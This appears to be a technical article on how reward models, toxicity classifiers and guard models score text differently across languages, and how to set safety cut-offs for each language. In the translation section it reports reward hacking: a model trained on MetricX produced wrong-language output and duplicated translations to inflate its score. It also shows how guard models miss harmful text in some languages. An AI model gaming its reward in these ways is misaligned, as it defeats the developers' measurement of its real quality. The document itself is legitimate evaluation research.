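The answer that switched languages is no better than before, but it now has by far the largest advantage. The best English answer's advantage has almost vanished. If this happened in many groups, the model would learn to switch languages and learn less about writing good English answers.

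This calculation uses an imaginary scorer. A real one might deduct points for an answer in the wrong language, and Zhou and colleagues measured their offsets by translating the prompt and the answer together. The CARB benchmark is closer to this case because it changed only the answer's language. Some of the reward models it tested tended to score English answers higher, even for Chinese prompts. Any incentive from those models would favour English over lower-resource languages.

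### Why models drift into English

Researchers have seen models change language during training, but in the clearest cases the reward had no offset between languages. Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained two small reasoning models on maths questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. In one version, the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, neither model ever kept both its reasoning and its answer in the language of the question. The rule that checks the answer treats every language alike, and the models moved to English because they solved more problems in it.

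Zhang and colleagues then compared two ways of rewarding the right language. The soft version gives 0.9 for a correct answer and another 0.1 for using the question's language. The strict version gives −1 to any answer in the wrong language or format, 0 to a wrong answer in the right language, and between 1 and 2 to a correct one, depending on how closely its reasoning follows the model's own English solution. These are averages over the five training languages:

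| Reward | 1.5B model, right language | 1.5B model, correct | 7B model, right language | 7B model, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.0% | 34.8% | 8.3% | 58.6% |
| Correct answer only | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 65.9% |
| Soft language reward | 0% | 46.8% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| Strict, first round | 99.2% | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% |
| Strict, second round | 99.5% | 42.7% | 99.4% | 61.8% |

The soft reward can fail when a model's only correct answers to a Korean question are in English. For example, when two of four answers are correct but in English and two are wrong but in Korean, the soft rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so the English answers have advantages of 1 and the Korean ones −1. Under the strict rule, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, and the advantages reverse. A small bonus for Korean helps only if the model already writes some correct Korean answers. When trained with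 the soft reward, the 7B model used the right language at least 90% of the time in the other four languages but never in Korean.

The strict rule lowers accuracy somewhat, particularly for the smaller model, although a second round of training recovers part of the loss. The rule also doesn't reliably make models use the right language for questions in languages outside the training set. The 1.5B model used the right language for only 33% of Arabic questions after the first round and 11% after the second.

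Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, found the same drift in another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their main measure is the share of maths answers that are both correct and in the question's language, averaged over ten languages. It fell from 6.0% to 3.3% after GRPO with rewards for correctness and format only. Adding a language reward raised it to 26.3%. But instructing the model to use the right language, before any GRPO, achieved 21.1%, so training contributed less than the rise to 26.3% suggests.

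When a model is poor at a language, its answers in a group may all fail a strict rule. They then get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Fan and colleagues start each question with part of a worked solution in the right language and gradually withdraw this help during training, which raised the result to 28.6%. They also tested mGRPO, which puts answers in several languages into one group. This is safe from offsets when a rule checks maths answers, but with a reward model it would create the competition in the earlier example.

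A language check can also remove the incentive that an offset creates, but only if the penalty is large enough. In the group with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, deducting 0.1 from the answer in the wrong language would leave it at 4.9, still well above the other scores. The deduction has to exceed the offset plus any real difference in quality that the developer wants the language rule to outweigh.

### Reward hacking in translation

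The closest observed case to the imaginary scorer comes from machine translation. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open multilingual model, to translate between many languages. They lacked human translations for most of these languages, so they used scores from MetricX as the reward. MetricX is a trained model that can score a translation by comparing it only with the original sentence. Its scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best.

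They also tried two safeguards. The first is a language check that gives −25, the lowest possible score, to any translation in the wrong language. The second is a word-alignment score, which falls when a translation leaves out or adds words.

| | Before training | MetricX alone | With language check | With both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations in the wrong language | 7.7% | 92.4% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
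| Average length in tokens (human translations: 62) | 83 | 40 | 79 | 65 |
| Overlap with human translations (spBLEU) | 17.3 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 19.5 |

When MetricX was the only reward, the model learned to exploit it, a problem known as reward hacking, and nine in ten translations were in the wrong language. One translation that should have been in Chinese was in Korean, yet it scored −2.36 on MetricX, which is close to perfect, and 97.9 out of 100 on a second metric, xCOMET.

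Liu and colleagues attribute this to the metric, which can't detect whether a translation is in the requested language. That explains why the metric didn't penalise the wrong language, but not why training pushed the model towards it. For that to happen, wrong-language output must often have scored higher than the alternatives. An offset between languages could cause this, but so could a model that translates better into some languages than others. Copying may also have contributed, since Liu and colleagues note that a metric of this kind can give a perfect score to a repetition of the original sentence. Separating these causes would require scores for equally good translations into different languages.

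The language check nearly eliminated translations into the wrong language, but the translations were too long and overlapped less with human ones than before training, even though xCOMET scores had risen. Only the two safeguards together improved both overlap and xCOMET scores over the original model. Human raters also favored the trained model in two language pairs. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred its translation in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

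A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned to exploit the reward in another way. MetricX can also compare a translation with a human one supplied alongside it. The model always wrote its translation twice, and MetricX treated the second copy as the human one. Checking only the output's language would not catch this.

### Filtering the training data

An offset can also change the mix of languages in the data before training, if a developer filters answers from all languages with one cut-off. In the earlier example, scores for equally good answers have a standard deviation of 5 and are 3 points higher in one language than in English. If the pool starts with equal numbers from both languages and the cut-off is the English median, 59% of the answers that pass are in the other language. With a cut-off two standard deviations above the English median, 78% are. Even if only a tenth of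 the pool is in the other language, it makes up 28% of what passes the stricter cut-off.

The extra answers in the lower-resource language are weaker than the English ones that the filter rejects, and they change the mix of languages in a way the developer didn't choose. Keeping the same top-scoring share of answers in each language would preserve the mix, but it would also keep poor answers in a language where all the answers are poor.

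Compression has the opposite effect when developers keep only pairs of answers with a wide gap in score. Suppose the same answers get normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 5 in English and 3 in another language. Keeping only pairs at least 5 points apart would retain about 48% of random English pairs and 24% of pairs in the other language. If each language started with half the pairs, the other language's share would fall to a third, although its answers differ just as much in quality.

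### English-trained reward models in other languages

Developers have far more preference data in English than in other languages, so they often want to reuse an English-trained reward model. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on preferences in one language and applied them directly to other languages, for summaries and open-ended conversation. Human raters preferred the resulting models to versions without this training, in more than 70% of cases in the best setting. The method worked both for reinforcement learning and for having the reward model pick the best of several answers. A reward model trained on a different language sometimes worked better than one trained on the same language.

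In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the two options more directly. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each language's version. They then measured pairwise accuracy on translations of RewardBench:

| Test language | Llama, trained on that language | Llama, trained on English | Qwen, trained on that language | Qwen, trained on English |
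|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

English training gave the best results in all eight comparisons. Hong and colleagues suggest that it disturbs the base model's internal representations least. A simpler explanation may be that only the English pairs were free of translation errors. Much of the advantage came from the Reasoning category, which includes code, where the Llama model trained on Chinese was right only 52.6% of the time. English training was clearly worse than Chinese training for Chinese chat, at 54.7% against 68.7% for Llama and 58.7% against 69.8% for Qwen. A model transferred from English can therefore have a high average and still be barely better than chance in one category.

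Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in each language. They sampled four answers to each of 10,000 prompts and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. According to an LLM judge, the English-trained reward model produced better chatbots than the target-language ones in three languages and tied in Chinese. Both answers in a pair are for the same prompt and in the same language, so adding a constant to every score in that language would not change the pairs. The results therefore support using English-trained reward models to rank answers within a language, but they don't show whether score levels match across languages.

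### CroCo: ranking 64 answers per prompt

*CroCo*, from May 2026, starts from the hypothesis that consistent rankings within each language are enough for multilingual training, even if score levels differ. The method trains EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B on their own answers. Of a model's 64 answers to each prompt, the one that the English-trained reward model scores highest becomes the preferred one. For the rejected answer, the method takes the one whose score is closest to

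average of the 64 scores − 2 × their standard deviation.

This is normally a poor answer but not the worst, because earlier work on English found that very bad answers make less useful examples. The rule also suits reward scales that differ between languages, because it uses the average and spread of each prompt's own scores. Shifting or compressing those scores doesn't change which answers it picks, provided that all 64 answers are in one language.

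The models are then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO does not use the size of the lead in reward score. One version is trained on pairs from a single language, and the other on pairs from all seven. The table gives the results for EuroLLM-9B. The first three columns of numbers come from EuroEval, a set of tests of knowledge, reading and language skills. The last two give the win rates of the version trained on all languages against the original model on open-ended prompts, adjusted for answer length.

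| Language | Original model | Change, one language | Change, all languages | Win rate, Qwen3.6 as judge | Win rate, Magistral as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | +1.0 | +1.1 | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| Dutch | 68.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| English | 56.8 | −0.4 | +0.3 | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| French | 52.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 58.3% | 54.4% |
| German | 47.4 | +1.0 | +1.2 | 56.8% | 54.7% |
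| Italian | 54.3 | +3.6 | −1.3 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| Spanish | 51.8 | −1.3 | +0.9 | 57.0% | 53.0% |

The gains on EuroEval are small, and single tests account for the largest changes. The Italian average rose by 3.6, mainly because one test of general knowledge rose from 52.6 to 62.0. The Spanish average fell by 1.3 because a different test dropped from 63.4 to 53.1, while the other three improved. For aya-3B, no average moved by more than 0.6. The paper reports 11 gains out of 14 for this model, but its table has only seven.

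Open-ended answers improved more clearly. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the trained aya-3B beat the original in all seven languages, by as much as 66.3% in Dutch. Results were less favourable with Magistral as the judge, and the trained model was slightly behind in Danish and English. EuroLLM-9B also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when trained separately on each. All of these gains were measured by LLM judges, with no human evaluation.

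The strongest result is that training on pairs never lowered either model's EuroEval results by more than 1.3 points. Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate translated example answers, lowered EuroLLM-9B's results by 3.8 to 9.9 points when it used all languages.

*CroCo* also compares pairs in the target language with English pairs alone. Target-language pairs did better in four of the six other languages, but Italian again accounts for most of the difference. Without Italian, English pairs improved results by an average of 0.6 points and target-language pairs by 0.3, so the experiment gives little evidence that translating the prompts was necessary.

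Two further tests varied the source of the training answers. When EuroLLM-9B learned from aya-3B's answers instead of its own, its Danish score rose by 1.7 points, but most other scores barely changed. In a separate test on Danish, the model wrote new answers throughout training, and the reward model scored them along the way. The resulting score stayed within 0.2 points of the original model's, whereas training on pairs prepared in advance raised it by about 0.6. *CroCo* suggests that continuous scoring amplifies the reward model's biases, but the evidence is weak because the test covered only one language, with 16 answers per prompt.

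### Pairs that mix languages

The multilingual version of *CroCo* doesn't fully test its hypothesis. The method section describes a separate dataset for each language, which would keep both answers in a pair in the same language. But the appendices include pairs whose answers are in different languages, and they report how often each language supplies the preferred answer and how often it supplies the rejected one. If the languages of the two answers were independent and equally common, six pairs in seven would be mixed.

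When a pair mixes languages, the level of each language's scores matters as well as the ranking within each language. Suppose two languages each have 64 equally good answers whose scores follow bell curves, and one language's scores are raised by half a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, that language would supply the top answer about 80% of the time, and the other would supply about three-quarters of the rejected answers. DPO would then teach the model to prefer one language as well as to prefer better answers.

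*CroCo* mostly avoided this problem because its reward model scored the seven languages at nearly the same level. Each language supplied preferred and rejected answers at similar rates. The same procedure could produce lopsided pairs with a reward model like those Zhou and colleagues tested, or if the languages included Greek and Hindi. A developer can avoid this risk by choosing both answers in each pair from the same language, then combining the pairs from all the languages.

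A mixed pair also raises the question of which language the prompt should be in. *CroCo* tested three options on EuroLLM-9B, with these changes on EuroEval:

| Language | Prompt in the preferred answer's language | Prompt in a random language | Prompt in the rejected answer's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| English | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
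| French | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| German | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

The first column matches the results for training on all languages, so the main experiment apparently used this arrangement. This arrangement teaches the model to answer in the language of the prompt, because the preferred answer always does so and the rejected one often doesn't. The arrangement in the third column teaches the reverse, and results fell in every language except Italian, where the average covers only three tests and one of them rose by 14 points. Some of the benefit of mixed pairs may therefore come from practice at using the right language, which doesn't require a reward model.

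### A reward hidden in a trained model

After DPO, a model can also serve as a scorer. The formula for the best model, turned round, gives an implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × log(trained model's probability of the answer / reference model's probability).

In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored answers in other languages using the implicit reward of a version of Llama 3 trained on English preferences. This reward is above zero if preference training made the answer more probable. They kept the prompt in English and added an instruction to answer in the other language, so that the input stayed close to the model's training data.

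To check the rankings, they compared them with GPT-4o's choices on 100 pairs per language. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | English | French | German | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, original answer | 71% | 69% | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| Prompt in the answer's language | 71% | 57% | 54% | 57% | 56% |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 71% | 48% | 46% | 47% | 46% |
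| Conventional reward model trained on multilingual chats | 65% | 63% | 62% | 61% | 62% |

With 100 pairs, each figure could be off by about 10 points, but the English prompt did better than the translated prompt in all four other languages. Changing the prompt's language therefore seems to affect which answer this scorer ranks higher, in addition to any equal shift in both scores. Translating the answers into English made the scores useless, perhaps because it blurred the differences between the answers. The advantage over the conventional reward model is too small to be sure of.

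The model then trained on pairs of answers selected using its own implicit reward, with both answers in each pair in the same language. After two rounds, its average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in these five languages rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. Longer answers explain part of this gain, since the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 12.3% to 18.2%. In a separate run with lower-resource languages, the unadjusted win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. Yang and colleagues had no human preference data in any of these languages.

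An implicit reward also lacks the free constant of an ordinary reward model. The trained model's probabilities for all possible answers to a prompt must add up to 1, so it can't make every answer more probable than the reference model did. The implicit reward therefore can't be 3 points higher for every answer to a Hindi prompt. This fixes the level of the scores for each prompt, but only relative to the reference model. A score of zero means that training left the answer's probability unchanged, which could be true of an excellent answer or a harmful one.

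## Setting a safety threshold that holds in every language

A safety gate shows or blocks each answer by comparing its score with a cut-off, so it relies on score levels and not just on ranking. The gate errs when it passes harmful text (a miss) or blocks harmless text (a false alarm).

Suppose a reward model gives safer answers higher scores, and a developer blocks everything below zero. In English, harmful answers average −6 and harmless ones 6, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5. Here are the errors in English and in three imaginary languages with the same spread:

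| Language | Harmful average | Harmless average | Harmful text passed | Harmless text blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6 | 6 | 12% | 12% |
| All scores 3 points higher | −3 | 9 | 27% | 4% |
| All scores 3 points lower | −9 | 3 | 4% | 27% |
| Harmful and harmless scores closer together | −3.6 | 3.6 | 24% | 24% |

An offset in the scores makes one kind of error more common and the other less common. Speakers of the second language see more harmful text, while speakers of the third have more harmless text blocked. Moving the cut-off by 3 points in each of these languages would return both error rates to their English levels.

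The fourth language has a different problem, which is that the scorer separates harmful from harmless answers less well. Moving the cut-off there reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To miss no more than 10% of harmful answers, the developer would have to block 13% of harmless answers in each of the first three languages and 44% in the fourth.

### The same cut-off in English and Ukrainian

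The Llama-based Skywork model that Zhou and colleagues tested is a real example of an upward shift. At the same cut-off, it passed 23% of English safety answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones, but it still ranked 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs correctly.

One of the prompts was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" In both languages, the model scored an answer that challenged the premise above one that accepted it. But the answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. Zhou and colleagues say the cut-off blocked the English version and passed the Ukrainian one.

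That outcome seems inconsistent with their other figures. They give this model's median score on the safety items as −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi, so a cut-off at the median for all languages should be far below −4.51, and both versions would pass. Still, the 8-point difference between the two versions is about as large as the gap between the English and Hindi medians, so this prompt doesn't look like an outlier.

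These acceptance rates don't measure how much harmful text would reach users. A cut-off at the median accepts half of all the answers by design, which nobody would choose for a real safety gate. The rejected answers are also only the worse ones in their pairs, so they aren't necessarily harmful. Some of the prompts come from XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. The worse answer to one of these can be a needless refusal, which is unhelpful but not dangerous. To measure how many harmful answers get through, someone has to label each answer as harmful or harmless in itself.

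### German text and Perspective API

Unlike reward scores, toxicity scores are higher for worse text, so an upward offset makes a gate stricter. The best-known example is Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that many websites and researchers have used to find abusive comments. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that readers will find a comment toxic.

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) machine-translated German tweets about Covid vaccines into English and scored both versions for toxicity. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a moderator using the recommended cut-off of 0.7 would have removed about ten times as many in German as in translation. Across the range of possible cut-offs, the German versions led to a median of about 430% more removals.

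German has plenty of training text, so a shortage of data is an unlikely cause. Nogara and colleagues found almost no change in scores when they translated Italian tweets into English, and Italian tweets scored higher once translated into German, which is evidence against machine translation having softened the insults. *From One to Many* (2024) reports a small check of translations from English, using 50 hateful sentences. Average scores were higher in German and Portuguese than in English, and 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher in Portuguese. Softening would have lowered these scores.

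Adjusting the German scores by a single constant wouldn't have fixed them. More than 10% of them took one of a few exact values, while scores in other languages were spread smoothly, which suggests a fault in the model. Nogara and colleagues also report that the gap between the German and English scores grew with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9. Much of that correlation arises because most English scores were close to zero, which makes the gap nearly equal to the German score.

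The scores date from 2022 and 2023, though a conference published a later version of the paper in 2025. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another tool. Platforms that replace it will need new cut-offs, because a cut-off of 0.7 may be stricter or more lenient with another scorer, by amounts that differ between languages.

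### A cut-off inside training

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt usually doesn't affect reinforcement learning, but it can when the reward depends on a threshold. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of open chatbots, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. When an answer's safety score was below a fixed cut-off, training used that score as the reward. Above the cut-off, it could use the helpfulness score.

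Suppose a rule of this kind has a cut-off of 0.2. A harmful answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a refusal scores 0.3 and 0.7. In English, the harmful answer's reward is 0.1 and the refusal's is 0.3, so training favours the refusal. If the safety model adds 0.15 to every score in another language, the harmful answer's safety score rises to 0.25, which is above the cut-off. Its reward becomes 0.8 while the refusal's stays at 0.3, so training favours the harmful answer.

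Training in that language would therefore favour the harmful answer, even though both reward models rank the two answers in the same order as in English. A developer who combines rewards in this way needs safety scores to be comparable across languages during training as well as when applying the safety threshold.

### Guard models at fixed thresholds

Many chatbots now rely on guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured how often five open systems missed harmful text and how often they flagged harmless text in 11 languages. The harmful cases were hateful statements without slurs or swearing. The harmless ones were deliberately similar to hate speech, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. Native speakers wrote or checked the cases.

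These are the results for three of the systems in five languages. "Alarm" is the share of harmless cases flagged, and "miss" is the share of hateful cases not flagged. The Hindi cases are written in the Latin alphabet, as Hindi often is online.

| Language | Toxicity classifier: alarm | miss | Qwen3Guard 8B: alarm | miss | PolyGuard: alarm | miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% | 42% | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
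| French | 42% | 54% | 30% | 12% | 63% | 5% |
| Portuguese | 58% | 25% | 26% | 12% | 64% | 4% |
| Arabic | 44% | 52% | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi | 58% | 19% | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

The toxicity classifier shows how an offset in scores between languages trades one kind of error for another. Its cut-off was 0.5 in every language, but its typical score on harmless cases ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. It missed more hate in French and raised more false alarms in Portuguese. Across all 11 languages, the rates of missed hate and false alarms had a correlation of −0.73.

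The two guard models have a worse problem in Arabic and Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues measured separation by AUC, the chance that a system rates a random hateful case as more harmful than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3Guard 8B reached 0.84 in English but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, and PolyGuard reached 0.87, 0.59 and 0.54. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, no cut-off would be acceptable at an AUC of 0.54. For example, a gate that missed 10% of the hateful cases would also block about 87% of the study's harmless ones.

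Native speakers could understand the text, averaging 86% accuracy over the hateful and harmless cases in Arabic and 92% in Hindi. A larger model didn't help much in these two languages. Going from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion one raised the average AUC in the other nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but raised it only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and left it at 0.54 in Hindi.

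Qwen3Guard 8B also had its lowest false-alarm rate in Hindi, where it missed more than three-quarters of the hate. Reporting only false-alarm rates would make Hindi look like the model's best language.

The error rates in ordinary use would be different, because the harmless cases are unusually difficult and both guards were built to judge requests to a chatbot rather than hate speech. The cases are also not translations of each other, so some languages may have harder ones. Sabadin and colleagues have a stake in the argument, since all three are connected to a company that sells detection of harmful behaviour, though they tested none of its products.

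Other evidence points the same way on misses. *CultureGuard* (2025) gives the share of harmful prompts that three guards caught on XSafety, a multilingual benchmark:

| Guard model | English | Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 70% | 11% to 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48% | 22% to 25% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 41% | 19% to 26% |

The low figures even in English suggest that these guards were not trained to flag some of the content labeled harmful in XSafety. This mismatch doesn't explain why the guards caught so much less in the other six languages.

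A guard's results on a benchmark can depend mostly on whether the two use the same rules. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived test questions from 17 regulatory sources on AI and pooled the results over 13 language settings. OpenAI's moderation service caught 1% of the plainest unsafe questions and none of a more subtle set, with no false alarms. It probably wasn't designed to enforce many of those rules. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which received the relevant rule with each question, caught 94% of the plain questions and 72% of the subtle ones, with false-alarm rates of 27% and 0% respectively. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as harmful before they can learn much from a miss rate.

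Some evidence suggests that training can reduce the differences between languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.88 for a guard trained on 11 languages, with little variation between them, although a guard can have the same F1 in two languages while missing more harm in one and raising more false alarms in the other. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a company's report on its own guard, describes training data with both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages, which should keep the guard from learning to treat a particular language as a sign of harm. The smaller version averaged 9.5% misses and 4.3% false alarms over seven benchmarks, but error rates in individual languages could be much higher.

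### Choosing and checking the cut-offs

A developer can set a threshold for each language as follows:

1. Write down what counts as harmful and choose a tolerable miss rate, such as 10%, along with a limit on false alarms.
2. Collect answers in each language from the system that the gate will protect, and have native speakers label them. Include harmless answers about dangerous subjects.
3. Set each language's cut-off so that few enough of its harmful answers pass.
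4. Measure misses and false alarms on answers not used to set the cut-off, and report both for every language with the number of answers behind them.
5. Repeat the measurement whenever the scorer, its instructions or the chatbot changes.

Separate cut-offs only work if the system knows which language it is reading, and language identification is unreliable for text that mixes languages.

The right threshold can vary a great deal between languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models that classify requests to a voice assistant and report how confident they are. The software acted on a classification only if confidence was at least 0.9. Among requests that a model classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version met the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average over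 50 languages. For one model, the threshold needed to keep errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages, although some of that range is chance because there were only 150 requests per language.

Here the single threshold was too strict outside English, though these were not safety decisions. If a guard model had the same pattern of confidence and blocked text only when 90% sure it was harmful, it would miss more harmful text in other languages.

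### How many labels it takes

Estimating the miss rate precisely takes a lot of data because only harmful answers count toward it. If 5 of 50 harmful answers pass, the miss rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If 30 of 300 pass, the margin is about 3 points.

The uncertainty matters even more when the same labels set the cut-off. If the developer picks the most lenient cut-off that passes only 5 of the 50 harmful answers, the true miss rate is more likely than not to be above 10%. To be 95% sure of staying below 10%, the developer has to leave a margin:

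| Harmful answers labelled | How many may pass | Harmless English answers typically blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 29% |
| 300 | 21 | 17% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 13% |

The last column uses the imaginary English scores from the start of the section. A language with few labels needs a stricter cut-off to give the same assurance, so its speakers have more harmless text blocked even if the scorer works just as well in their language.

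Yao and colleagues found this problem in real models. They chose each language's threshold to keep the error rate within 5% on labelled examples, without a margin, and then tested it on new requests. With 83 labels per language, the error rate exceeded 5% in 54% to 62% of trials, depending on the model, and with 500 labels it still did in about half. More labels bring the error rate closer to 5%, but keeping it reliably below 5% requires a margin. With a statistical test that builds in a margin, 300 labels were enough to approve a threshold in 63% and 55% of trials for two of the models, but in only 11% for the third.

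Comparing languages also takes many labels. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages, each with a true error rate of 10% and 100 test cases. The measured error rates of the best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 points by chance alone. They estimate that detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. These counts apply separately to harmful and harmless cases. Variations on one sentence provide less information than the same number of independent examples, so real traffic is also better than templates here.

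Finding the harmful answers may take more work than labelling them. If 2% of a chatbot's answers in a language are harmful, a random sample would need about 15,000 answers to contain 300 harmful ones. Labelling only the answers that the scorer rates as dangerous would leave out the harmful ones it rates as safe. A smaller sample can work if it includes more answers with suspicious scores and fewer with safe-looking ones, as long as the calculation weights the answers to match their proportions in real traffic.

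The labels themselves are also uncertain. In the French part of Sabadin and colleagues' test, individual native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful. A French cut-off based on the official labels would have a precise error rate, but that rate would be measured against a standard that many French speakers reject. If several people label each answer, the developer can see where labels are disputed and clarify the rule before buying more.

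Where labels are scarce, translating text into English before scoring is worth testing. Yao and colleagues found that translation cut the average gap at the 0.9 threshold to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. After translation, Khmer had the lowest share of requests above the threshold with all three models. In a safety gate, the translator could also lose a threat or an insult that depends on wording, so the developer should measure the combined errors of the translator and scorer on text originally written in the other language. If neither approach keeps both errors within their limits, human reviewers who speak the language can check the uncertain cases.

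### After an update

Updating a scorer to a new version can make all the cut-offs wrong at once. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares old and new versions of three LLM judges. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral judge gave the same grade 93% of the time, and the gap between grades for sound and flawed work fell from 0.73 standard deviations in the old version to 0.24 in the new one.

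A new cut-off can correct for a lenient judge, but not for one that gives nearly every answer the same grade. To tell which problem a judge has, the developer can keep a fixed set of labelled answers in every language and score it with each new version of the judge before release. The developer should also add some fresh answers each time, because a new chatbot may make mistakes that the old set doesn't contain.
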